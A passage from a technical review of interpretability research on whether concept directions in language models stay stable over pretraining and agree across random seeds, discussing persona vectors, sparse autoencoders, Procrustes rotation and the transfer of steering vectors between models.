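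The published angles are therefore consistent with a direction that hardly moves over the last nine tenths of a run, but also with one that ends up nearly as far from its earlier position as another seed's direction would be. Early in the run, almost none of the subspace at step 1,000 would remain by step 10,000, unless successive rotations tend to cancel out.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, directly measured another kind of direction, the persona vector, for four character traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B. A persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on text it writes in character and on text it writes under an opposite instruction.

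Adjacent checkpoints gave similar vectors throughout the run. But at the earliest checkpoint where the method worked, 0.22% of the way through training, the cosine with the final vector was only about 0.3, an angle of about 73°. The cosine then rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. So a vector can change little between adjacent checkpoints and still move far over the whole run. The early vectors were still related to the final ones. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.05, and adding the early vectors to the finished chat model's activations pushed its answers toward the trait.

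The 73° probably overstates how far the model's own representation moved, because each checkpoint generated its own example texts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues collected up to 100 texts per trait and kept those that another model judged coherent and in character. Texts from early checkpoints often failed this test, which left fewer examples and a noisier mean. The content also changed, with cruelty for pleasure, for example, becoming more common in the "evil" texts early in training. Averaging activations over the same texts at every checkpoint would separate the change in the model from the change in what it wrote. The same experiment on another open model, Apertus-8B, showed less drift overall, but its earliest available checkpoint comes later, at 1.4% of training.

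Results from sparse autoencoders suggest the same for a much larger set of directions. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a series of sparse autoencoders on checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Early in the run, most features had low cosine similarity to their final directions. The similarity then rose quickly and leveled off at high values late in training. Many directions kept moving after the feature's meaning had settled, as judged from the texts that activated it most strongly. Finding that a concept appears early and persists therefore doesn't show that its direction has stopped moving.

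Xu and colleagues tracked each feature by starting each later autoencoder from the one for the previous checkpoint and training it for far fewer steps than the first. This could keep a feature near its old direction and make the drift look smaller than it was. They report a check indicating that the method did not produce the convergence, but the check does not establish how much the method might have reduced the measured drift.

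Some of the early distance may arise simply because the model has not yet learned the concept. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, to follow features across checkpoints. Most features began to form around one particular point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. Before a feature forms, the angle to its final direction does not measure drift, because the concept has no direction yet. The choice of "early" checkpoint can therefore change the answer a great deal.

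### Both comparisons with one instrument

The persona and autoencoder studies did not compare seeds. No published study appears to report both the angle between a labelled concept's early and final directions and the angle between that concept's directions from different seeds. However, whole activation spaces and model outputs have been compared both within a run and between seeds.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted the best rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 in one layer of a Pythia-70M run. Its distance from no rotation was 16.8, compared with 32.0 between seeds. In 512 dimensions, a distance D corresponds to an average cosine of 1 − D²/1,024 between a direction and its rotated copy. By this formula, directions moved by about 44° within the run and differed by about 90° between seeds. The average gives every direction equal weight, so a particular concept's direction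 could have moved much more or much less.

The model outputs show a similar pattern. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, a run's answers agreed with its own final answers at a kappa of about 0.5. Finished models with different seeds agreed with each other about as much. A run's answers matched its final answers more closely than those of a finished model with a different seed did only after this point.

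*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports both an angle between seeds for concept directions and a noise floor, which the MultiBERTs and PolyPythias studies lack. Two models trained from different seeds had sets of concept directions about 90° apart at every layer, even after the models were aligned by their read-outs. This is close to the roughly 91° expected for random sets. The noise floor within a single model was near 20°, so estimation error accounts for little of the difference between those two seeds. If the Pythia probes had a floor that high, the 20° between their last checkpoints could be entirely noise, and their directions might hardly be moving by then. But the floor was measured on a different model, with directions fitted in a different way, so the Pythia probes could have a higher or lower one.

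## Do different seeds hold the same directions in different coordinates?

The directions for a concept in two seeds are usually close to 90° apart. The two models may represent the concept in unrelated ways, or in the same way but in different coordinates. A symmetry in training puts the raw angle near 90° in both cases, so researchers align the models' coordinates before comparing them. After alignment, the activations of different Pythia seeds match closely overall, but their individual features match only partly.

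### Why raw directions are nearly perpendicular

The numbering of a model's coordinates is arbitrary. The model's output stays the same for every text if we swap coordinates 5 and 301 of the residual stream in the token embeddings, the normalization parameters, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The following derivation shows that training is as likely to produce the swapped model as the original. Li, Zhang and Arora made this argument about the inputs of fully connected networks in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020), and the derivation extends it to the residual stream.

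The initial weights are drawn at random from the same distribution for every coordinate, so the swapped starting point is as likely as the original. Adam, the optimizer used to train BERT and Pythia, computes each weight's update from the history of that weight's own gradients. The swapped model has the same gradients in swapped positions, so it makes the same updates in swapped positions. It is therefore still a swapped copy of the original after one step and, by induction, after every later step. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) works through this induction for the running averages that Adam carries from one step to the next.

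Any relabelling of the coordinates therefore gives an equally likely run. If the fitting method also treats all coordinates alike, as a difference of means does, then relabelling the model relabels the concept direction v in the same way. Averaged over all possible seeds, v must have the same value in every coordinate:

E[v] = c · (1, 1, …, 1)

For two runs A and B with independent seeds, the expected dot product is E[v_A] · E[v_B], which comes entirely from this all-ones component. Subtracting the mean coordinate from each direction removes the component and makes the expected cosine exactly zero. In Pythia, the average direction is zero even without this subtraction. The initial weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so reversing the sign of the whole residual stream gives an equally likely run, and the average direction must therefore equal its own negative.

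Individual pairs of seeds stay close to this average. With the all-ones component removed, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1) for any two directions in a model of width d. Random directions have almost the same standard deviation, so they are the right baseline for comparing independent seeds, but a lenient one for comparisons within a single model.

The symmetry holds throughout training, so raw angles between seeds should be near 90° at every checkpoint. The MultiBERTs angles of more than 80° are consistent with this, but they would occur whether the seeds had learned identical representations with differently numbered coordinates or had learned nothing in common.

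The argument does not apply within a run, because later checkpoints inherit their coordinates from earlier ones, or between runs that share weights. McCann trained a small transformer to track nested brackets, then trained four more using the first model's input and output weights, which stayed fixed. A steering vector for nesting depth from the first model worked about as well on the other four without any alignment. Directions for two other properties, which the shared output weights constrained less, transferred less well.

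### Relabelling and rotation

Researchers often describe seeds as differing by a rotation. Relabelling only reorders the axes, but a rotation can turn an axis into a mixture of all the others, so rotations are a much larger family of changes.

With plain gradient descent and Gaussian initial weights, training would treat all rotations alike, as Li and colleagues showed for fully connected networks. Adam breaks this symmetry because it scales each weight's update separately. In rotated coordinates, each gradient is a mixture of the original ones, so scaling them separately produces a different update. Normalization layers also break the symmetry because they multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain.

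A finished model's weights can absorb rotations of its coordinates even if training did not treat those rotations alike. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, worked out which coordinate changes the weights can absorb without changing the model's output. They considered models like Pythia, in which each layer normalizes what it reads from the residual stream. Once the normalization gains are folded into the next matrix, the weights can absorb any rotation, but not a stretch of one axis more than another. Normalization divides the whole activation by its length, so stretching one axis changes the values along all of them.

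| Change of coordinates | Can other weights compensate exactly? | Is the changed run equally likely under Adam? |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation | Yes, after folding in the gains | No |
| Uneven stretching or shearing | No | No |

Relabelling symmetry is enough to make raw directions from different seeds nearly perpendicular, so a raw angle near 90° is not evidence that the seeds differ by a general rotation. Individual axes may still match across seeds under a different numbering. Coordinate 5 in one seed has no special relationship to coordinate 5 in another, but it could behave just like coordinate 301 in that other seed.

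### Procrustes alignment

To find out whether two seeds share a representation, we can look for the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. We run the same text through both models and collect the activations in two matrices, A and B, with one row per token. After subtracting each column's mean, we look for the matrix R that minimizes

‖AR − B‖²

where R must be orthogonal (RᵀR = I). This means R can rotate or reflect the activations but cannot stretch them. Expanding the square gives

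‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM), with M = AᵀB

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes that trace as large as possible. The solution, which *Rotate2Think* (2026) credits to Schönemann (1966), comes from the singular value decomposition of M:

M = UΣVᵀ, so R = UVᵀ

The trace cannot exceed the sum of the singular values in Σ, because no entry of an orthogonal matrix is larger than 1. It equals that sum when R = UVᵀ.

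As an invented example, take the two-coordinate model in which "wonderful", "pleasant", "dull" and "dreadful" had the activations (4, 2), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the sentiment direction was (3, 1). Suppose that in a second seed the same words have the activations (−2, 4), (0, 2), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The difference of means in the second seed is (−1, 3), which is at right angles to (3, 1). Used unchanged on the second seed, the first seed's direction gives the words scores of −2, 2, −2 and 2, which are useless for sentiment. Procrustes alignment gives

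M = [−7 13; −5 7] and R = [0 1; −1 0]

This R is a quarter turn. It maps (3, 1) to (−1, 3), and the scores return to 14, 6, 4 and −4. The two seeds represent sentiment identically, even though their raw directions are perpendicular.

Real activations never match this exactly, so the fit must be tested on inputs that weren't used to make it. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, enough to fit some accidental patterns in a small sample. Murphy and Brostow fitted their rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no word stems with the first set. To check that a good score required real correspondence, they also fitted rotations after shuffling which word was paired with which.

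### Using the vocabulary as shared coordinates

An earlier method avoided fitting a rotation by using the vocabulary, which all the MultiBERTs share. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) multiplied each weight vector by the model's own embedding matrix to get a score for every token. Relabeling or rotating a model's coordinates changes its weight vectors and embeddings in the same way, so these scores stay the same.

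Dar and colleagues correlated the token scores of weight vectors from two MultiBERTs seeds and averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers. They then looked for the one-to-one matching of layers that gave the highest total of these averages. Most layers matched the same-numbered layer in the other seed. When they compared the weight vectors directly, the matching looked random, as relabelling symmetry would predict.

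This was early evidence that the difference between seeds is partly a change of coordinates. But it concerns the average similarity of whole layers' weights, which can be high even when two layers represent a particular concept differently. Dar and colleagues also used the vocabulary to pass activations from a larger GPT-2 model to the top layers of a smaller one that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Only three of 11 attempts clearly beat chance, with about 70% accuracy where guessing gives 50%.

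### One rotation between Pythia seeds

McCann ran the most direct test of rotation between seeds, using nine Pythia-70M models of width 512. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one seed and applied it to the others, first unchanged and then after a Procrustes rotation. He measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always predicting the mean activation scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

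Without alignment, the average explained variance at the seven sites tested ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, and it was negative at every site from the output of layer 2 onward. With one rotation for each pair of models at each site, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The lowest value after rotation was at the input to the first layer, where the activations vary in only a few directions.

McCann does not describe a separate set of inputs for testing the rotation, so the rotation may have overfit. This is probably a small problem for high-variance directions if the fit used anything close to the 65,536 token positions in the main dataset. A bigger concern is that an autoencoder can reach high explained variance on another model if the rotation lines up the directions with the most variance, even if the features along those directions mean something else. In the small bracket-tracking models, McCann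 also gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. It reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, close to the 0.976 to 0.990 it achieved on other seeds after rotation.

McCann's second measure is stricter. For each autoencoder feature, he correlated its strength on one seed's activations with its strength on another's, token by token. Depending on the site, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 without alignment and between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. Rotation therefore recovers some of the correspondence between features, but most features at most sites still fire quite differently in the two models.

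The remaining disagreement could reflect real differences in what the seeds learned, but some of it could come from the autoencoder. A feature fires only when an activation is far enough along its detecting direction, so a small error in the rotation can switch it on or off. Broad concept directions such as sentiment might transfer better than thousands of narrow features. McCann did not measure the angle between labelled concept directions after alignment, which would answer this more directly. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* measured angles after alignment and found them still near 90°, but it aligned its two models using their read-outs instead of their activations.

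*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared independently trained transformers of several sizes and found that the residual stream was consistently more stable across training runs than the attention heads that write to it. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. Models trained from different seeds can therefore produce similar activations with attention heads that behave differently.

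### Moving steering vectors between models

Steering tests whether a direction has the same effect in another model, which a high correlation between activations does not guarantee. At layer 3 of one Pythia-70M seed, McCann built difference-of-means vectors for sentiment, the choice between two names, and the size of numbers, using 20 sentences per class for each. He then added the vectors unchanged to other seeds.

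All three vectors changed the other seeds' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and at one point describes it as a reversal of sign. He measured the change with KL divergence, which gives its size but not its direction, so the result cannot show a reversal. A more cautious reading is that the vectors pointed in directions unrelated to the concept and disrupted the other models. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would fix this, but reports no rotated steering vectors for Pythia.

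Murphy and Brostow moved steering vectors, after alignment, between language models that differ in much more than the seed. They tested 56 source-and-target pairs drawn from 17 models. For each word, they calculated the direction in activation space that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, then rotated it into another model. They compared its side effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the second model's own vector for the same word. For example, a push toward "dog" should also increase the model's tendency to produce "puppy" more than "carburetor".

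With a fitted rotation, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 in the middle of the models and 0.72 in late layers, compared with zero or below for rotations fitted to shuffled words. The rotation's correlations were 92% as high as those of the best unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and shear and reached 0.85 and 0.78. Most of this gap disappeared when Murphy and Brostow also adjusted for how much each model's activations vary along different axes.

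Rotation sometimes transfers directions better than linear regression. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors transferred by rotation (Procrustes alignment) scored an average of 5.6 points lower on the study's faithfulness score than the target model's own vectors, while linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results. Rotation has fewer ways to fit noise, which could offset its inability to correct differences in scale.

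Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used an unrestricted least-squares map to transfer concept vectors between chat models of seven to eight billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families. They tested eleven concepts, including happiness, fairness and refusal. When they fitted the map on texts about the same concept, the transferred vector moved the target model's output toward the concept in 212 of 216 cases. Without the map, or with a random one, transfer mostly failed.

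The low failure rate is weaker evidence than it appears. If the map is fitted on fewer texts than the source model has dimensions, it can usually reproduce the target model's activations on those texts exactly. When it does, and the steering vector is a difference of means over the same texts, the map must turn that vector into the target model's own steering vector, even if the two models have nothing in common.

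In a more informative test, Huang and colleagues fitted the map on texts about a different concept. Failures rose to only 17 of 216, so the map captured some structure that the concepts share. Part of that structure may be the format of the texts, since seven of the eleven concepts used questions with two answer options. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) similarly uses learned maps to carry steering vectors from small models to larger ones in the same family.

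If such different models share some directions after a linear map, seeds of the same model probably do too. But a transferred vector can steer successfully even at a large angle to the target model's own vector. At 60°, for example, its component along the target's vector is still half its length, and steering more strongly could make up for the difference.

### Is the rotation between seeds uniformly random?

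McCann makes the stronger claim that the rotation between any two Pythia seeds is indistinguishable from a uniformly random one. If so, the axes of the residual stream would have no shared meaning across seeds. He supports the claim mainly with two tests.

The first test measures the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which represents no rotation. The distance averaged 31.99 across 56 combinations of seed pair and site, while a uniformly random rotation gives about √(2 · 512) = 32.00. The second test compares the eigenvalues of R, which lie on a circle and describe the angles through which R turns, with those of random rotations. The two distributions matched almost perfectly.

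Neither test distinguishes a random rotation from a simple relabelling of the coordinates. For example, suppose a relabelling moves each coordinate to the next position, and coordinate 512 to position 1. Its distance from the identity is exactly 32, and its eigenvalues are 512 evenly spaced points on the unit circle. It would therefore pass both tests, even though it sends every axis exactly onto another axis.

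Relabelling symmetry even predicts the distance of 32, whatever else is true of the rotation. This follows from

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

One seed's coordinates are numbered randomly relative to the other's, so which entries of R fall on the diagonal is also random. The trace therefore has a mean between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Both are tiny compared with 2d = 1,024, so the distance must be close to √1,024 = 32.

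McCann's third test does rule out a pure relabelling. He searched for the relabelling closest to each R and found an average distance of 29.6, whereas a pure relabelling would give zero. He says the distance fell slightly below 32.0 because the search finds accidental matches even in a random matrix. By a separate calculation, the average distance from a uniformly random rotation to its nearest relabelling should be at least 29.8, or at least 29.6 if the search can also flip signs. McCann does not state whether his search could, so the result does not rule out a slight preference for the axes.

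The fitting procedure can also make a rotation look more random than it is. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) proves that when the data leave some directions undetermined, any rotation of those directions fits equally well. It fitted its rotations on 750 claims in models with at least 3,072 dimensions, so most of each rotation was arbitrary. McCann probably used many more tokens than dimensions, which would make the best rotation unique. But noise can still determine the fit in directions where activations barely vary, and McCann's tests weight these directions as heavily as the most important ones.

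Separately trained models can differ most in directions where their activations vary little. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned models trained on different languages and examined the error that remained. About 93% of it lay outside the ten directions in which the target model's activations vary most, and 68% to 74% lay outside the top 50. A high-variance concept direction may therefore align well even when the overall error is large, while a direction for a rare property may not.

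### Are the axes partly shared?

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested the axes directly. They recorded the activations of 12 language models on 627 sentences. For each coordinate in one model, they found the coordinate in another model whose values correlated most strongly with it across the training sentences, then measured the correlation for that pair on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations.

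The matching allows for any relabelling, because it can pair a coordinate in one model with any coordinate in the other. If the axes were arbitrary, a random rotation would not change the score on average. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. All 12 pairs of models showed a small drop. One pair was two Pythia-160M seeds, which had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.30, and a similar drop after rotation.

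These results only slightly contradict the claim that the relationship between seeds is uniformly random. In every comparison, a rotation chosen to maximize the match did far better than the original axes. Matching coordinates one to one would therefore miss most of what the models share, because it is not aligned with their axes. The residual stream has a weakly privileged basis, and de Varda and colleagues found that the preference for this basis grows during training.

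The same pattern appeared for interpretable properties. de Varda and colleagues looked for the single coordinate that best tracked each property, including grammatical correctness and ratings of how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. For the ratings, the best coordinate's correlation was on average 0.03 higher with the original axes than with rotated ones, and it was higher in nine of the 12 models. Linear readouts of the properties also put more of their weight on a few coordinates with the original axes than after a random rotation.

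De Varda and colleagues suggest Adam as one possible cause. Because Adam scales each weight's update separately, some coordinates of the residual stream may end up taking most of their input from a few units inside a layer. Those units have a natural set of axes, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Separately trained models might develop similar units, which would make the coordinates they feed into partly similar too. This explanation is compatible with relabelling symmetry, since the similar coordinates would be numbered differently in each seed.

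The axes also matter for aligned comparisons of the MultiBERTs and PolyPythias probes. Because of their sparse prior, the probes would not rotate exactly with the activations, and a comparison would mix that effect with real differences between seeds. A difference of means avoids this problem because rotating every activation applies the same rotation to the difference.

### Rotation between checkpoints

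McCann also applied the autoencoder test within a single Pythia-70M run, comparing layer 3 at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.907 on the checkpoint it was trained on, but −0.86 when applied unchanged to the other checkpoint. The coordinates had changed too much for it to work, even though the later checkpoint was trained from the earlier one's weights. A rotation raised the explained variance to 0.73.

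That is lower than the 0.85 to 0.99 between finished seeds. The early and late checkpoints of one run may therefore have more differences that a rotation cannot correct than two finished models do. Part of the remaining gap could come from a change in the overall scale of the activations, which a rotation does not change. The comparison within the run covers only one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

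The order is reversed for the rotation's distance from the identity, which was about half as large between the checkpoints as between seeds. These distances correspond to average angles of about 44° between the checkpoints and 90° between seeds. The angles follow from the formula for ‖R − I‖², because tr(R)/d is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated copy. The 44° is probably too high, because noise in the poorly determined directions tends to push the fitted rotation away from the identity.

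The distance between checkpoints is about half the distance between seeds, but it does not follow that the drift covers about half of the "volume" of rotations, as McCann describes it. The distance between the checkpoints, 16.81, corresponds to a trace of about 371, while the trace of a uniformly random rotation averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Rotations this close to the identity are therefore a vanishingly small share of all rotations. The checkpoints were too far apart for an autoencoder to transfer unchanged, but their coordinates were still much more closely related than those of independent seeds.

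The drift was much smaller in one of McCann's bracket-tracking models between steps 30,000 and 58,000. An autoencoder moved unchanged between those checkpoints still explained 90% to 95% of the variance, and a rotation raised this to at least 98%. Both checkpoints came from the second half of the run, whereas step 3,000 is 2% of the way through a Pythia run. The difference is consistent with drift slowing late in training, but the models and tasks are too different to compare the numbers directly.

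## Are late-training directions more reproducible across seeds than early ones?

No published study of language models appears to have directly measured whether concept directions from different seeds become more alike late in training. Within a single run, a direction changes less from one checkpoint to the next late in training, but this doesn't show that directions from different runs become more alike. The indirect evidence is mixed. In the larger Pythia models, next-token probabilities and the overall geometry of activations become more similar across seeds late in training, but answers to multiple-choice questions do not. In the smallest models, none of these clearly becomes more similar late in training.

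### Settling down without agreeing

Suppose two runs have sentiment directions 60° apart at step 10,000, after we align the models' coordinates. Each direction then rotates by only 1° per thousand steps, turning a random way each time. Both directions look settled, but at step 143,000 they are still about 61° apart.

A falling learning rate is enough to reduce drift between checkpoints. If the rate falls to a tenth and nothing else changes, a direction that was turning by 20° per thousand steps will turn by about 2°, even if the model has no tendency to settle on a particular representation. The angle between consecutive checkpoints roughly follows the learning rate schedule in the PolyPythias, but does not strictly follow it in the MultiBERTs. Smaller updates do not make separate runs converge on the same direction, although they can remove some random jitter from each.

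The raw angle between seeds can't be used to tell whether late directions are more reproducible either. It stays above 80° throughout training in the MultiBERTs, but the relabelling symmetry means we would expect this no matter how much the seeds had in common. A useful measure must not depend on how each model numbers its coordinates. Next-token probabilities, answers to questions and the similarities between a model's own activations all meet this condition.

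### Next-token probabilities

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart the predictions of PolyPythias seeds are at each stage of training. For the same context, one seed gives each possible next token s a probability p(s) and another gives it q(s). The KL divergence between them is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

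The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile. They used five seeds for each of the five model sizes, with checkpoints at step 0, at every doubling from step 1 to 512, and at every doubling from step 1,000 to 128,000. They found four phases.

| Steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are learning |
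|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Very little, as predictions stay close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How frequent each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use the context |
| 2,000 onward | Falls slowly, faster in larger models | How to use more distant context |

The rise in divergence after step 256 is surprising because every model's prediction error keeps falling. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose the true probabilities of three possible next words are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Early on, two seeds both predict 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so their divergence is zero and each has a cross-entropy (the usual training loss) of 0.97. Later, one predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other predicts 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The cross-entropy of each has fallen to 0.68, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.07 because they now make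 different mistakes.

The last phase begins when the models start to gain more from a long context. Fehlauer and colleagues measured this by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token from the preceding 400 tokens and from only the preceding 50. They link the change to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They suggest that these heads may also stabilise training, but the evidence is only that the two changes happen at about the same step.

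In the smallest models, the divergence between seeds mostly levels off after step 2,000 and ends close to its value at step 0. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that these models never converge to a shared solution. But the seeds may still have more in common at the end of training than at the start. At step 0, they give every token nearly the same probability, so their predictions differ little. Trained models make much more definite predictions, so two of them can show the same divergence even if they have learned much of the same information.

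The results for the largest models may understate how much normal runs reconverge, because four of the ten possible seed pairs include a run with loss spikes. The five seeds were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and seed 3 is one of the two runs with loss spikes at 410 million parameters.

The learning rate could also affect the timing of the phases, since it is still rising during the most rapid changes. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the three smallest model sizes share a learning rate and still differ in how their seeds converge. The schedule therefore can't be the only cause.

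The pattern is broadly similar on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The MultiBERTs allow only a partial replication, because their official checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases. The available checkpoints show a sharp divergence followed by a slow reconvergence, as in Pythia.

Agreement between seeds varied widely around the average, depending on the word. For frequent tokens, it stabilised at a fairly high level from step 256 to step 2,000. For rare tokens, it fell sharply and was lower at the end of training than at the start. Seeds also agreed more on function words, such as determiners and prepositions, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Most function words are also frequent, but a regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported the same conclusions.

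This unevenness could matter for concept directions. Sentiment, for instance, depends heavily on adjectives and verbs, which are among the words whose predictions vary most between seeds. But these results measure agreement between models' predictions. Models trained from different seeds could assign different probabilities to "dreadful" as the next word and still represent its meaning in the same way.

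### Multiple-choice answers

Van der Wal and colleagues compared each PolyPythias run's answers with those of seed 0, so their results cover nine pairs per size instead of all 45. They calculated Cohen's kappa from the observed agreement p_o and the agreement p_e expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Agreement between seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. On a test with four options that the models choose equally often, two seeds would give the same answer to about 78% of the questions at the peak and about 63% from step 10,000 onward.

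Agreement with a run's own final answers, by contrast, rose to about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then rose again. Some of this rise is inevitable, because the last checkpoint must agree perfectly with itself. Still, for more than nine tenths of training, each run's answers, at least, moved closer to its own final ones without getting any closer to those of seed 0.

Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the early peak occurs because all the models initially choose the same incorrect baseline answers, so it probably doesn't show that the seeds learned to solve the questions in the same way. For example, a model that has learned little more than word frequencies might choose whichever option contains the most common words. Every seed learns roughly the same frequencies, so they would all choose the same option. Kappa corrects for a shared tendency to choose the first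 option, but not for a shared rule that selects the first option on one question and the third on the next.

The peak in kappa comes after the closest agreement in next-token probabilities, which is around step 256. By step 1,000 those probabilities are diverging. The two results are compatible because kappa depends only on which option ranks first. If two seeds have the same top-ranked option, kappa counts this as full agreement, even if one gives it a 40% probability and the other 80%. This could also be why kappa stays flat late in training while the probabilities of the larger models slowly reconverge.

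Correlations between seeds can mislead in a similar way. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two untrained models can have almost identical, nearly uniform predictions, yet a correlation near zero because their small deviations from uniform are random. Two models that predict only word frequencies will have a correlation near one, even if one is much more confident than the other and their probabilities therefore differ greatly.

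### The geometry of the activations

The most relevant data on activations come from de Varda and colleagues. Besides testing whether seeds share individual axes, they compared the seeds' overall geometry at 29 Pythia checkpoints, using two seeds at each of the five sizes. They used representational similarity analysis, which calculates how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs (196,251 pairs for the study's 627 sentences), then measures how well one model's similarities match the other's. Rotating either model's activations doesn't change the result, so the seeds don't need to be aligned first.

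This similarity between seeds rose throughout training in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but peaked and then declined in the smaller ones. The rise is the best available evidence that late representations are more reproducible than early ones in the larger models. The difference between sizes resembles the one in next-token probabilities, where larger models reconverged faster. But each size had only one pair of seeds, so the data can't show how much the curves would vary with a different pair.

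The decline in the smaller models may be related to saturation, a loss of performance late in training that affects small language models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, and that it dropped most in the smallest models. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because the 160-million-parameter models also lost accuracy while their geometry kept becoming more similar.

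In the larger models, the geometry of sentence representations also became more similar across seeds between steps 256 and 2,000, while the next-token probabilities diverged. From the output measurements alone, we might have concluded that the seeds' internal representations were diverging too.

The result may depend on the choice of sentences, which come from 168 short passages on many subjects, with three or four sentences in each. Models trained from two seeds could have a high similarity score because both group sentences from the same passage, even if they represent the differences within a passage quite differently. *Dogs aren't Cars* describes this problem in vision models for another similarity measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), where agreement about categories dominates the score when the inputs span many of them. In that study, the lowest-capacity models had the highest scores,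 so greater similarity does not always mean that models have learned more of the same detail.

De Varda and colleagues also tracked how much better individual axes match between seeds than randomly rotated axes do. This gap averaged 0.003 at step 0, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and rose to 0.014 at step 143,000. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000. The gap grew at all five model sizes, so the axes became slightly more reproducible even in the small models whose overall geometry was becoming less similar.

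*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) offers a more qualitative comparison of four seeds of a small language model, using a measure of how parts of the network respond to small changes in the data. The curves for different token patterns had a similar overall shape in every seed. The seeds differed most after these curves had separated from one another. As with the multiple-choice answers, the seeds were most alike when the models had made the fewest distinctions.

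A comparison between architectures suggests that some local structure becomes reproducible early in training. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with a fully trained Mamba model. For each of 10,000 tokens, the study found the ten tokens with the most similar activations in each model and counted how many appeared in both lists. By step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training, Pythia's overlap with Mamba was already high and matched its overlap with its own final checkpoint. Measures of how the activations spread across the whole space took until about 25% of training to stabilise. The study didn't compare seeds, but because Pythia and Mamba differ in much more than seed, the result suggests that models differing only in seed would also agree early on which tokens are most similar.

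### Earlier results from image networks

Researchers studied convergence between seeds in image networks before they had enough repeated training runs of language models. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection from different initial weights and found that some groups of neurons in one network closely resembled groups in another.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, used canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by any invertible linear change of coordinates. It finds a weighted sum of one layer's coordinates and a weighted sum of another's that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until no dimensions remain.

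Morcos and colleagues used canonical correlations to compare image classifiers within groups of five that differed in their initial weights. Wider networks reached more similar solutions, and groups with more similar representations were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and distance. Cosine and Euclidean distances between the raw activations did not reveal these differences in similarity.

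Morcos and colleagues also tracked directions within single networks during training. Many kept changing after performance had levelled off, but the hundred that stabilised earliest remained stable, while the hundred least stable soon lost their correlation with their earlier versions. Late drift may therefore be concentrated in parts of the representation that are unnecessary for the task. But the similarity between seeds was measured only in finished networks, so the results don't show whether different seeds share the directions that settle first.

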